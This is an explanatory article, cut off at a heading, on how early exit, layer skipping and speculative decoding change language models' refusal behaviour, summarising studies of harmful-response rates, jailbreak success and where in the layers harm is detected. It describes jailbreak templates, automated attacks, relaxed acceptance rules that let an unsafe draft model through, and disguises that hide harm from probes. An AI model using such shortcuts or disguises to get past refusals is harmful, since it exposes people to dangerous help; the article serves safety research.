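# Early Exit and the Safety Behaviour of Language Models

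## What early exit saves and what counts as safe behaviour

Early exit reduces the computation needed to run a large language model. A language model normally passes text through a fixed stack of layers, often 32 or more, before it produces the next word. With early exit, it predicts the word from an intermediate layer, called the exit layer, and skips the layers after it. Related methods skip chosen layers in the middle of the stack. Some models run one block of layers repeatedly, and the equivalent shortcut is to run the block fewer times. Engineers have judged these shortcuts mainly by speed and accuracy, which don't show whether the shortened model still refuses what the full model refuses. Most tests of this question are from 2025 and 2026.

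In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, with two passes through its repeated block instead of the usual four. The model kept 89% of its accuracy on school maths problems, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. An engineer who checked only the maths score would have missed this rise and seen only a modest loss of accuracy with half the computation.

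### From prompt to token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models at issue here are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and every layer revises that state. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's state separately. The layer adds its result to what it received:

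$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is the layer's computation. After the last layer, the output head converts the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

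Early exit is possible because every layer outputs a state of the same size, so the output head can read the state from any of them. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) applied the head after each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 1 7B while the model completed a programming exercise. The first layers gave irrelevant predictions. Later ones converged on the final token, usually a few layers before the end, though not always smoothly. For one token, the prediction was already "range" at layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". The word "for" at the start of a loop took all 32 layers to predict, although it looks like an easy guess. Exiting at the wrong layer produces a different token, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, this can lead to a different answer.

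A trained language model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). In both phases, attention uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token at every layer: a key, which is used to calculate how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. These do not change once computed, so the system stores them in the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the cache at 6.7 GB for a single text of 8,192 tokens in Llama 2 13B, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) take up 26 GB.

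Early exit leaves gaps in the key-value cache. If a token exits at layer 16 of a 32-layer model, it has no keys and values for layers 17 to 32, but any later token that runs those layers needs them. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent systems fill these gaps with entries computed from the exit layer's state. So even a token that runs every layer may depend on approximate entries for earlier tokens.

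### What stopping early saves

Take a model with 32 layers, and suppose that 60% of the tokens leave at layer 16 while the rest run to the end. The average token then uses 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 32 = 22.4 layers, which saves 9.6 layers out of 32, or 30% of the layer computation. More generally, if a share $p$ of tokens leaves after a fraction $r$ of the layers, the saving is $p(1-r)$ and the largest possible speed-up is

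$$\frac{1}{1-p(1-r)}$$

That comes to about 1.4 in the example. Liu and colleagues describe a more favourable case, in which 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers and a single request runs 3.1 times as fast.

Early exit saves less than that in real models. In the programming exercise, Elhoushi and colleagues found that a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation of its own could have saved at most 26%. The possible savings seem to be smaller still in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with an ideal rule that was given, in advance, how closely each layer's prediction matched the final one. With accuracy losses of up to 5% allowed, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B skipped the most layers, 7.26%, on a test of general knowledge. Llama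 3 8B skipped 0.18% on the same test.

Wei and colleagues tested models as released, but special training can make the middle layers much more useful as exits. An early-exit model worth deploying has usually been retrained or fitted with new components, so a change in its refusals during safety tests may come from the retraining as well as from the missing layers.

Skipping layers also doesn't necessarily save time. During decoding, much of the time goes on fetching the model's weights from memory, so a server handles many users' requests together to make use of each fetch. If even one of those requests needs the deep layers, the server has to fetch their weights. With eight requests in the 60% example, and independent exits, all eight leave early in fewer than 2% of steps. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *vSkipper*, measured the problem on FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3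 8B in which a small trained component, the router, decides which layers each token runs through. FlexiDepth skips 8 of its 32 layers on average, yet it decoded 14.6% to 21.0% more slowly than the unmodified model. Da and colleagues then built a serving system around it that, near the server's capacity, cut average response time by 36.8% on maths problems and 13.6% on a set of reasoning tasks. The system turns skipping on only when the load is heavy enough for skipping to help, so the same request can run through different layers on a busy server than on a quiet one.

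The computation saved also depends on the length of the answer. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) measured computation for whole answers, from the first prompt token to the last output token. On maths problems, FlexiDepth needed about 14% less computation than full-depth Llama 3 8B. On harmful requests it needed 78% more, because its average answer grew from 123 tokens to 358. Part of that growth is probably because the model refused less often, since refusals are shorter than compliant answers.

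### Refusals, false refusals and jailbreaks

After its main training on text, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add this tendency through safety training, which trains the model further on examples and feedback that favour declining such requests. An answer that declines a request is called a refusal. Safety training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. This error is a false refusal, which some laboratories call over-refusal. Developers track false refusals alongside harmful answers. Anthropic, for instance, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests while its over-refusal rates were among the lowest of any recent model.

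Trained refusals are one of several protections. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines them with separate classifiers that monitor for misuse and with detection work after the fact. Early exit affects the refusals most directly, because they depend on the same stack of layers that early exit cuts short. Azizi and colleagues, like Li and Harris, tested openly released models without any outer protection, so the rates they report describe the models' own behaviour, not that of a complete commercial service.

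A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Some jailbreaks are fixed templates into which people insert a request. Others come from an algorithm that keeps adjusting the wording until the model complies.

### Three measures

The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The attack success rate is the same measure for harmful requests delivered through a jailbreak. Both depend on a judge, usually another language model, which labels each answer as harmful, safe or refusing. Azizi and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, while Li and Harris used WildGuard. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore reflect the judges as much as the models.

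Neither rate can show that a model has become useless. When Azizi and colleagues cut Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model with no repeated block, to a quarter of its depth, its harmful-response rate fell from 8.9% to 4.7%, but it could no longer solve any of the maths problems in the test.

The third measure, the refusal gap, brings in harmless requests. It is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Here is how it works out for five imaginary models, each given 100 requests of either kind:

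| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly tells them apart | 90 | 5 | 85 points |
| Lenient | 50 | 0 | 50 points |
| Strict | 100 | 50 | 50 points |

A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both have a refusal gap of zero, as they should, because neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the lenient and strict models have the same gap even though the lenient one may give harmful help in half of all cases and the strict one turns away half of its legitimate users. The refusal gap should therefore be reported with the harmful-response rate.

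### Plain requests and deliberate attacks

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether the model still refuses a harmful request when someone makes it directly. The second is whether it still refuses when someone tries to get round the refusal.

Even at full depth, a model that refuses plain harmful requests may still answer them under a jailbreak. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, put 100 plain harmful requests to four open models, and none gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. With 18 jailbreak templates, three of the four gave a harmful answer to every request at least once. This measure favours the attacker, since each template got 100 tries per request and one success was enough. But Li and Harris found a similar gap with fewer tries. On plain requests from one prompt set, full-depth Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B had similar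 harmful-response rates of 3.8% and 4.4%. Under jailbreaks written by people, the rates were 9.0% and 38.3%.

Kapoor and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to harmful continuations that greedy decoding never chose. For the plain requests, it was 0.004 in two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 in Mistral 7B, although all three had a harmful-response rate of zero under greedy decoding. The harmful-response rate therefore depends on how the system picks its tokens as well as on the model.

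Six prompt sets recur in the tests of early exit and its relatives:

| Prompt set | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for standardised testing, plus a stock of jailbreaks written by people | Plain refusal, attacks |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions, each with the opening of a compliant answer | Plain refusal, targets for automated attacks |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests, harmless ones on matching topics, and a collection of attack prompts | Plain refusal, false refusal, attacks |
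| WildJailbreak | Harmful and harmless requests, many in disguises modelled on real users' jailbreak attempts | Attacks, false refusal |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful questions, with a scheme for grading how useful an answer would be to a wrongdoer | Plain refusal |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, with unsafe counterparts | False refusal |

A result on "HarmBench" may come from the bare requests, the same requests inside human-written jailbreaks, or an automated attack that starts from them. The rates differ several-fold between these, so the name of the set is not enough to tell what a result measures.

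Reducing depth can also either weaken or strengthen a model's resistance to attack. In the looped models, Azizi and colleagues found that combining fewer loops with jailbreak templates produced more harmful answers than either did alone. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, an automated attack on an early-exit version of Llama 3 8B succeeded on 28% of HarmBench requests at full depth and 4% when the model stopped at layer 15.

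## How a model decides to stop early, and when the full model checks the result

An early-exit system needs a rule for when to stop and a way to turn the model's state at that point into a sensible token. The simplest rule is to stop every token at the same layer. This rule was used in the early-exit version of Llama 3 8B that resisted an automated attack better at layer 15 than at full depth. Many other methods choose a depth for each token separately. In speculative decoding, the early layers only propose tokens, and the full model checks each one before it becomes part of the answer. If the check is exact, each answer, including a refusal, is as likely as it would be from the full model, which early exit without a check does not guarantee.

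### Stopping when the prediction looks confident

Most rules that choose a depth for each token follow CALM, which Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. After each layer, the system computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system outputs that layer's most probable token. Otherwise it runs the next layer. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores:

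- the gap between the probabilities of the layer's two leading tokens
- the similarity between the states before and after the layer, since a state that has stopped changing may be finished
- the output of a small classifier that estimates whether the layer's leading token matches the final one

The probability gap generally saved the most layers. On news summaries, with a fairly loose tolerance for differences from the full model's text, the 8-layer decoder used an average of 2.62 layers per token and the model ran 2.57 times as fast.

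CALM requires some training, because an output head normally learns to predict from only the last layer. Schuster and colleagues trained the model to reduce the combined prediction error of all its layers, then froze it and trained the classifier. They used news articles to summarise, sentences to translate into French and questions about Wikipedia passages, so the data contained little that a model would refuse.

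A confidence rule could undo a refusal. In an invented example, a 32-layer model receives a harmful request, and the system checks the probability gap at layer 16 against a threshold of 0.60.

| First word of the answer | Probability at layer 16 | Probability at layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| "I" (as in "I can't help with that") | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| All other words | 0.10 | 0.07 |

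The gap at layer 16 is 0.78 − 0.12 = 0.66, so the system exits and outputs "Sure". At full depth, the model would most likely have begun a refusal. The error also affects the rest of the response, because every later token builds on "Sure", including tokens that run through all 32 layers.

A threshold of 0.70 would have prevented this exit. But the gap only measures how clearly one word leads at layer 16, not whether layers 17 to 32 would reverse the order, as layers 22 to 26 briefly did with the word "range" in the programming exercise. Early exit can also cause the opposite error, where a middle layer begins a refusal that the full model would not have given.

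CALM has two features that limit such errors. The first is a threshold that falls as the answer gets longer, because Schuster and colleagues found that early mistakes do more damage to the whole text than late ones. For a base threshold $\lambda$, the threshold at token $t$ of at most $N$ is

$$\lambda'(t) = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

where $\tau$ controls the speed of the fall. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and the value of 4 that they used for summaries, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends at 0.72. Refusals usually begin in the first few words, so this helps a little, but a difference of 0.1 is small.

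The second feature is a statistical guarantee. The developer picks a measure of dissimilarity between texts, scaled from 0 to 1, and a tolerance $\delta$. A calibration procedure then tries ever lower thresholds on sample prompts and keeps the last one that passes a statistical test. With probability of at least 95%, the chosen threshold satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\big] \le \delta$$

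The guarantee bounds only the average difference between the early-exit answer and the full model's answer, so it can hold even when the system loses all its refusals. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and early exit turns every refusal into a compliant answer with the maximum dissimilarity of 1. The average rises by only 0.01, so a system with a tolerance of 0.1 could still pass. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, which is a poor assumption for jailbreaks.

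The same procedure could be much more useful for safety, because it accepts any bounded measure of risk. A developer could calibrate the threshold on a sample of harmful requests, using the harmful-response rate as the risk. This calibration would cover plain requests like those in the sample, but not attacks that someone later adapts to the system.

### Training the middle layers to answer

LayerSkip trains the model so that its middle layers produce better predictions. During training, Elhoushi and colleagues skip layers at random, rarely near the bottom of the stack and more often near the top. This layer dropout makes the model depend less on its last layers. They also train the model to predict the next token from intermediate layers through its single output head. In its plain early-exit form, LayerSkip stops every token at the same chosen layer.

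LayerSkip training made early exits more accurate, but they remained much less accurate than the full model. At layer 16 of 32, the original Llama 2 7B answered 0.6% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and the LayerSkip version answered 11.8%. At full depth, the original model answered 58.5% correctly. The training can also change how the model performs at full depth. With all layers running, Llama 3 8B's score on school maths problems fell from 54.2% to 45.0%. So even at full depth, a test of the LayerSkip version is little evidence of how the original model behaves, and vice versa.

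For these experiments, Elhoushi and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on 52 billion tokens of general text and code, and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. Both were base models that had not had safety training, so a LayerSkip model made from them needs that training afterwards to refuse harmful requests. If the safety training corrects only the last layer's predictions, as ordinary fine-tuning does, it may improve refusals less at the early exits than in the full model.

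Balcony freezes the original model and attaches a small trained module at each exit. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) describes these modules as fine-tuned copies of the model's last layer, with exits at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. Each module learns to imitate the full model's predictions, so it can learn to refuse only to the extent that its training text contains situations in which the full model refuses. Balcony has no separate safety stage to supply them.

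Balcony keeps the backbone frozen, so researchers can compare its early exits with the original full-depth model. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* uses Balcony for this reason. A change in behaviour at an exit can still come from either the missing layers or the module added there.

### Routers that skip layers and loops that stop

A router can let a token skip some layers and still go through later ones. Mixture-of-Depths, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, builds routers into a model from the start of pretraining. Each layer with a router processes only a fixed share of the tokens, those with the highest router scores. The rest skip the layer unchanged.

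FlexiDepth adds routers to a trained model. According to *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026), its 8B version has routers in the last 16 of 32 layers and keeps the original model's weights frozen. Each router comes with an adapter, a small network that adjusts the state of a token that skips the layer so that the next layer can use it. On 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, FlexiDepth ran 89.18% of the layers, skipping about 3.5 of the 32. Da and colleagues gave an average of 8 skipped layers, so the saving seems to vary a good deal with the prompts.

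*Dr.LLM* (2025) trains its routers on about 4,000 examples and reports that other routers of this type need hundreds of thousands. Its routers can also run a layer twice. The examples come from a search for good paths through the layers, and the training rewards accuracy and low computation but doesn't take refusals into account.

Among these methods, only SafeDepth includes safety in its training. Li and Harris first train the adapters to reproduce the output of the layers they replace. Next, they train the routers and adapters together to save computation without changing the text. Finally, they refine the router with safety feedback on complete answers. The router's choices depend on the token's state, the layer number and whether the model is in prefill or decoding.

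A router's choices depend on the model's internal states, so later fine-tuning can change them even if the router itself stays the same. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* gives an example from SkipGPT, another method with routers, which trains the router first, then freezes it and fine-tunes the model. The system ran 80.75% of its components before the fine-tuning took effect and 97.44% afterwards. This slowed the system and probably did no harm, but fine-tuning may not always increase the share of components that run. A developer who fine-tunes such a model to repair its refusals may also change which layers run.

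Recurrent-depth models save computation by running fewer loops. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model, was trained with a randomly varying number of loops, so it can run with different numbers of loops after training. The user can set the number or let the system stop once another loop barely changes the predicted probabilities.

Ouro normally runs four loops and has a trained exit gate. After each loop $t$, the gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, provided that the model has not stopped already. The chance of having stopped by loop $t$ is then

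$$1 - (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_t)$$

and the system stops when this figure passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 and then 0.5, for instance, the total is 0.2 after one loop and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the second loop.

Both models learned to loop by training on large, general collections of text. Ouro's gate learns from whether another loop improves next-token prediction. Ordinary text contains very few tokens that determine whether a model refuses or complies, so the gate gets little training signal that such tokens need more loops.

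### The missing keys and values

All methods that let tokens leave at different depths must deal with the gaps in the KV cache. Shen and Zou sort the earlier solutions into four types:

- Recomputing: the system saves the token's state at the exit and runs the skipped layers later, if another token needs them. This is accurate but gives back much of the saving.
- Copying the state: the system feeds the exit layer's state to each skipped layer and computes only the keys and values from it. CALM does this.
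- Masking: later tokens can't attend to the token at the layers it skipped.
- Ordering the exits: no token may run deeper than the token before it, so no layer ever lacks an entry. This limits how freely tokens can exit.

Schuster and colleagues tested copying with an ideal exit rule that always picked the full model's token. The system used an average of 1.53 of 8 layers, and its summaries scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with reference texts, against 38.32 for the full model. When they instead copied the exit layer's finished keys and values into the deeper layers, the score fell to 23.02. The near-match with the full model may not fully hold for today's chat models, because CALM's model processed the article with a separate encoder that always ran in full, so the gaps left by skipped layers affected only the summary.

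For a refusal, masking looks the riskiest of the four. If the word "can't" exits early, the deep layers that help choose the next words can no longer attend to it directly, so the model could lose part of its refusal while writing it. This is a conjecture based on how the method works. Shen and Zou measured only its effect on accuracy and speed.

Shen and Zou fill the gaps in the keys and values differently. They make a copy of each layer with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which runs about 2.4 times as fast. A token that exits the original layers continues through the rounded copies, and each copy stores the token's keys and values where the original layer would have. With Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, the average token left the original layers after about 3 of 32. The system ran 1.78 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%. Rounding all the layers was slightly faster,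 but accuracy fell to 69.8%. Since most of the computation happens in the rounded copies, the system's safety probably depends more on the rounding than on missing layers. None of the paper's eight benchmarks tests refusals.

The systems also differ in how they process the prompt. River-LLM makes all prompt tokens exit at one shared depth. DREX, Liu and colleagues' serving system, runs the whole prompt at full depth and exits early only while generating the answer. This difference could matter a lot if the model detects a harmful request while processing the prompt.

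### When other people's requests affect the exit

When a server handles requests together, their tokens rarely qualify for an exit at the same moment. Some systems make all the tokens in a step exit if more than half of them pass the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried this rule on a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B, with 64 requests at a time and an exit after layer 15 of 40. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the rule forced 28% of tokens to exit even though their own scores were below the threshold. Accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 43.0% when the same early-exit model handled each request alone.

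Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusals, but the same thing could happen to the first word of an answer. Under a majority rule, the model might exit at a middle layer and answer a harmful request with "Sure" because most of the other users' tokens in the batch were easy. A safety test that sends one request at a time would miss this.

DREX never forces a token to exit. A token that fails the threshold waits at the exit layer until the server has collected enough such tokens to make a pass through the deep layers worthwhile. In tests on five tasks, Liu and colleagues found that handling requests together this way caused no statistically significant loss of quality beyond the loss from early exit itself.

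Rounding can still change a few exit decisions. Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests in the batch. Liu and colleagues compared exit decisions for identical text processed in batches of 64 requests and one request at a time. The decisions agreed for 99.71% to 99.88% of tokens, and every disagreement was within 0.042 of the threshold. When they switched to slower calculation routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 20,055 decisions agreed.

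In the invented example, the gap of 0.66 was 0.06 above the threshold, so rounding errors of this size would not have changed the outcome. But with a threshold of 0.64, the same request could get "Sure" on a busy server and a refusal on a quiet one.

Whole answers differ more often than single decisions do. Between the two batch sizes, 68% to 70% of the early-exit model's documents stayed identical, compared with 84% to 88% for the model without early exit. Exit decisions explain only some of the changes, since in 23 of 31 changed documents the first difference was at a token that had run all the layers.

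### Early layers draft, the full model checks

Speculative decoding works because a model can check several tokens in parallel faster than it can write them one by one. A fast draft model writes a few tokens, and the full model then computes its probabilities for all of them in a single pass. In self-speculative decoding, the draft comes from the early layers of the same model. LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al.) drafts tokens using the layers up to an exit layer, then runs the remaining layers on those tokens together. Under greedy decoding, the system keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token with the full model's choice, and starts a new draft.

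This was 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary decoding, depending on the model and task. The check can reuse the early layers' computations. It also leaves no gaps in the cache, because every token kept in the text has gone through all the layers.

With sampling, a simple comparison is not enough, because the full model could reasonably have chosen any of several tokens. Two groups, led by Yaniv Leviathan and Charlie Chen, independently worked out a rule that solves this. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the draft gives to token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the full model gives to it. The system draws a token from $q$ and accepts it with probability

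$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If the full model rejects a drafted token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\ p(x) - q(x))$, so replacements come only from tokens to which the draft gave a lower probability than the full model did.

The result has exactly the full model's distribution. A token can reach the output by acceptance, which has probability $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(p(x), q(x))$, or as a replacement. Call the total chance of a rejection $R$. It equals the sum of $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$ over all tokens, because both $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, so whatever the draft overrates in some tokens it must underrate in others. Therefore

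$$P(x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + R \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ p(x)-q(x))}{R} = p(x)$$

In a simplified case, the next token can only begin a refusal or a compliant answer. The early layers assign most of the probability to the compliant token, while the full model assigns most of it to the refusal token.

| | Refuse | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's probability, $p$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Draft's probability, $q$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
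| Chance of acceptance once drafted | 1 | 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 |
| Drafted and accepted | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Added by replacement | 0.6 | 0 |
| Final probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The system complies 10% of the time, just like the full model, even though the draft would comply 70% of the time. Plain early exit would have kept the draft's 70% rate. For longer drafts, the system applies the rule from left to right and discards everything after the first rejection, so the match with the full model holds for the whole answer. A bad draft slows the system down because the full model rejects more of it, but it does not change the distribution of the answers.

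### What can break the guarantee

Some systems accept more drafted tokens than the exact rule allows, because every rejection slows generation. Suppose a system accepts any token to which the full model gives a probability of at least 5%. In the two-token case, "comply" has 10%, so the system accepts it whenever the draft proposes it. The probability of complying rises from 10% to 70%, even though the full model has checked every token.

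*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) tests six such relaxed methods on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. It measures how much of the full model's performance each method retains:

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{draft}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{draft}}}$$

Here $x$ is the system's score on a benchmark, and the target is the full model. A value of 1 means the system scores the same as the full model, and 0 means it scores the same as the draft. In the two-token case, the exact rule gets 1 and the 5% rule gets 0.

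DREX departs from the guarantee in another way, because it never checks tokens that passed the exit threshold. It does check the guesses it takes from the exit layer so that it can continue while a token waits for the deep layers. Its answers therefore match those of the early-exit model, including any errors, rather than those of the full model. If the operator sets the threshold so high that no token can exit, DREX becomes ordinary self-speculative decoding. A system described as "speculative" may therefore not check every token with the full model.

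Even under the exact rule, rounding can make the output differ from that of ordinary decoding. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the two methods on three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, using greedy decoding (temperature zero). Under strict acceptance, 90.66% of the outputs were identical character for character, and Kadadekar attributes the differences in the rest to rounding. In 10 of 2,859 comparisons, the difference changed how an automatic classifier scored the answer's safety. The three pairs refused 79%, 97% and 98% of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and these rates were the same with and without speculative decoding.

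Kadadekar also built a deliberately harmful draft model by training Llama 3.2 1B on human preference data with the labels reversed, so that it favoured the worse answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93%. When it drafted for an unchanged Llama 3.2 3B, the 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the normal draft.

This is good evidence that the tested software applies the check correctly, which matters because an error there could let a draft's behaviour through. It is weaker evidence about speculative decoding in general. The test ran at temperature zero, where the result already follows from the mathematics and even the relaxed rule tested, typical acceptance, becomes almost as strict as exact matching. Kadadekar did not test sampling, where a relaxed rule could accept far more harmful tokens. For a single pair of models, the test could also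 have missed a change of up to about 8 percentage points. The drafts came from separate small models, so the early layers of a model like LayerSkip still need their own safety test.

### How much early exit still saves, and who uses it

The possible savings from unchecked exits have become very small in many recent models, unless someone modifies them. In the test by Wei and colleagues with an ideal exit rule, the six unmodified models could skip these shares of their layers:

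| Model | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues describe a downward trend across generations in how much skipping models allow. The drop from Llama 2 to Llama 3 fits this trend, but gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model, allows the most skipping of all. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models tend to be better suited to early exit, and that dense models are better suited than mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of a layer's parameters.

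They also found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B settled on its final predictions in later layers than the base version did. Fine-tuning after pretraining seems to shift decisions towards the last layers. Safety training is part of this fine-tuning, so refusals may be among the behaviours that early exit is most likely to prevent.

Early exit could save more than these percentages, because the ideal rule required a layer's scores for the whole vocabulary to resemble the final ones, which is stricter than requiring the same leading token. Shen and Zou used the looser standard on Llama 3.2 1B, to which they had added trained exit layers. They calculated a possible speed-up of 3.3 times on school maths problems, with a 6% drop in accuracy, assuming that exit decisions and cache repairs took no time. Large savings therefore depend on changing the model by retraining it, adding trained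 exits or, as in River-LLM, adding lighter copies of its layers, which needs no training.

Even retrained models do worse on harder tasks when they exit early. Liu and colleagues found that LayerSkip models could summarise news 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast with little loss of quality, but early exit lowered their scores on school maths problems by up to 33 percentage points.

This may be why there is little sign of early exit in commercial use. Shen and Zou write that existing techniques have largely stayed within academic research. Speculative decoding, by contrast, is common. Kadadekar lists four widely used serving programs that support it: vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's TGI.

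Busy servers could change this balance, because when a server handles hundreds of requests at once, checking drafts takes up computation that it could use for other requests. In tests by Liu and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B and sampled text, EAGLE-3, a popular drafting method, ran 1.25 times as fast as ordinary decoding with 16 requests and 0.99 times as fast with 528. With simulated exits, in which 90% of tokens exited after a quarter of the layers, DREX's advantage grew from 1.18 to 1.79 times over the same range. None of the real models they served exited that often without a large loss of quality. If one did, operators with heavy traffic would have a strong financial reason to stop checking.

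## Where in the layers a model recognises harm and forms a refusal

Early exit skips a model's later layers, so its effect on refusals depends on which layers produce them. Research on ordinary full-depth models suggests that harm becomes detectable within the first few layers, while the refusal forms in the middle and late ones. A model that exits in between could therefore answer a harmful request even though the harm was already detectable in its early layers.

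### Reading the state and changing it

Researchers use probes and interventions to find the layers where a model recognises harm and forms a refusal. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to sort prompts by the model's internal state. To build one, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the state after a given layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from there. They train the classifier on some of these states and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the state contains information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use this information, and the information may not even be about harm. For example, if all the harmful prompts mention weapons and none of the harmless ones do, a probe that detects mentions of weapons will get a perfect score.

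An intervention changes the model's internal state while it is running. Researchers can remove a piece of information, add it, or swap in the state from another prompt. If the answer changes, that suggests the model depended on what they changed, but a large enough change can disrupt a model whatever its content, so these experiments need a control. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, compares its interventions on refusal with random changes of the same size.

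Probes and interventions can identify different layers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used both on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layer 7, by 2.49 standard deviations, but no intervention there, at any strength, passed both of the paper's causal tests for refusal. Interventions worked best at layer 10, where the prompts were slightly less separated.

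Even so, layer 10 may not be a safe exit. When researchers change the state at layer 10, layers 11 to 28 still process the change and turn it into words. An early exit would skip those layers. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output head after each layer, matches early exit more closely. Elhoushi and colleagues used this method with the programming exercise.

### Harm is detectable within a few layers

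Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes did little better than guessing before the first layer, but their accuracy approached 80% after it and passed 95% a few layers later. The results were about the same for base models, so models seem to learn the distinction during pretraining. Differences in style may explain some of the accuracy, since the harmful prompts came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones.

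The probes could also distinguish between harmless, plainly harmful and jailbreak prompts. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the simpler of two classifiers got 98% right after three layers. This is limited evidence that the model recognises the harm in jailbreaks that early, because jailbreaks often contain strings of odd characters or long role-play instructions, and a probe can identify them from those features alone.

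Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, used probes to map harm detection layer by layer in six Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3-4B, detection jumped at the first layer and became steadier with depth. They also disguised harmful prompts, for example as fiction. Different disguises hid the harm at different depths, and no layer caught them all. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, text added before the request mostly defeated the probes in deep layers, while text added after it did so in the middle ones.

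The "harm" in this map is defined rather narrowly. Liu, He and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 descriptions of sexually explicit images and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 91.1% of a set of jailbreaks about illegal and forbidden activities, so it had learned something broader than sexual content. Because the set contained only jailbreaks, the figure doesn't show how often the probe flags harmless prompts.

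### Middle layers connect harm to refusal

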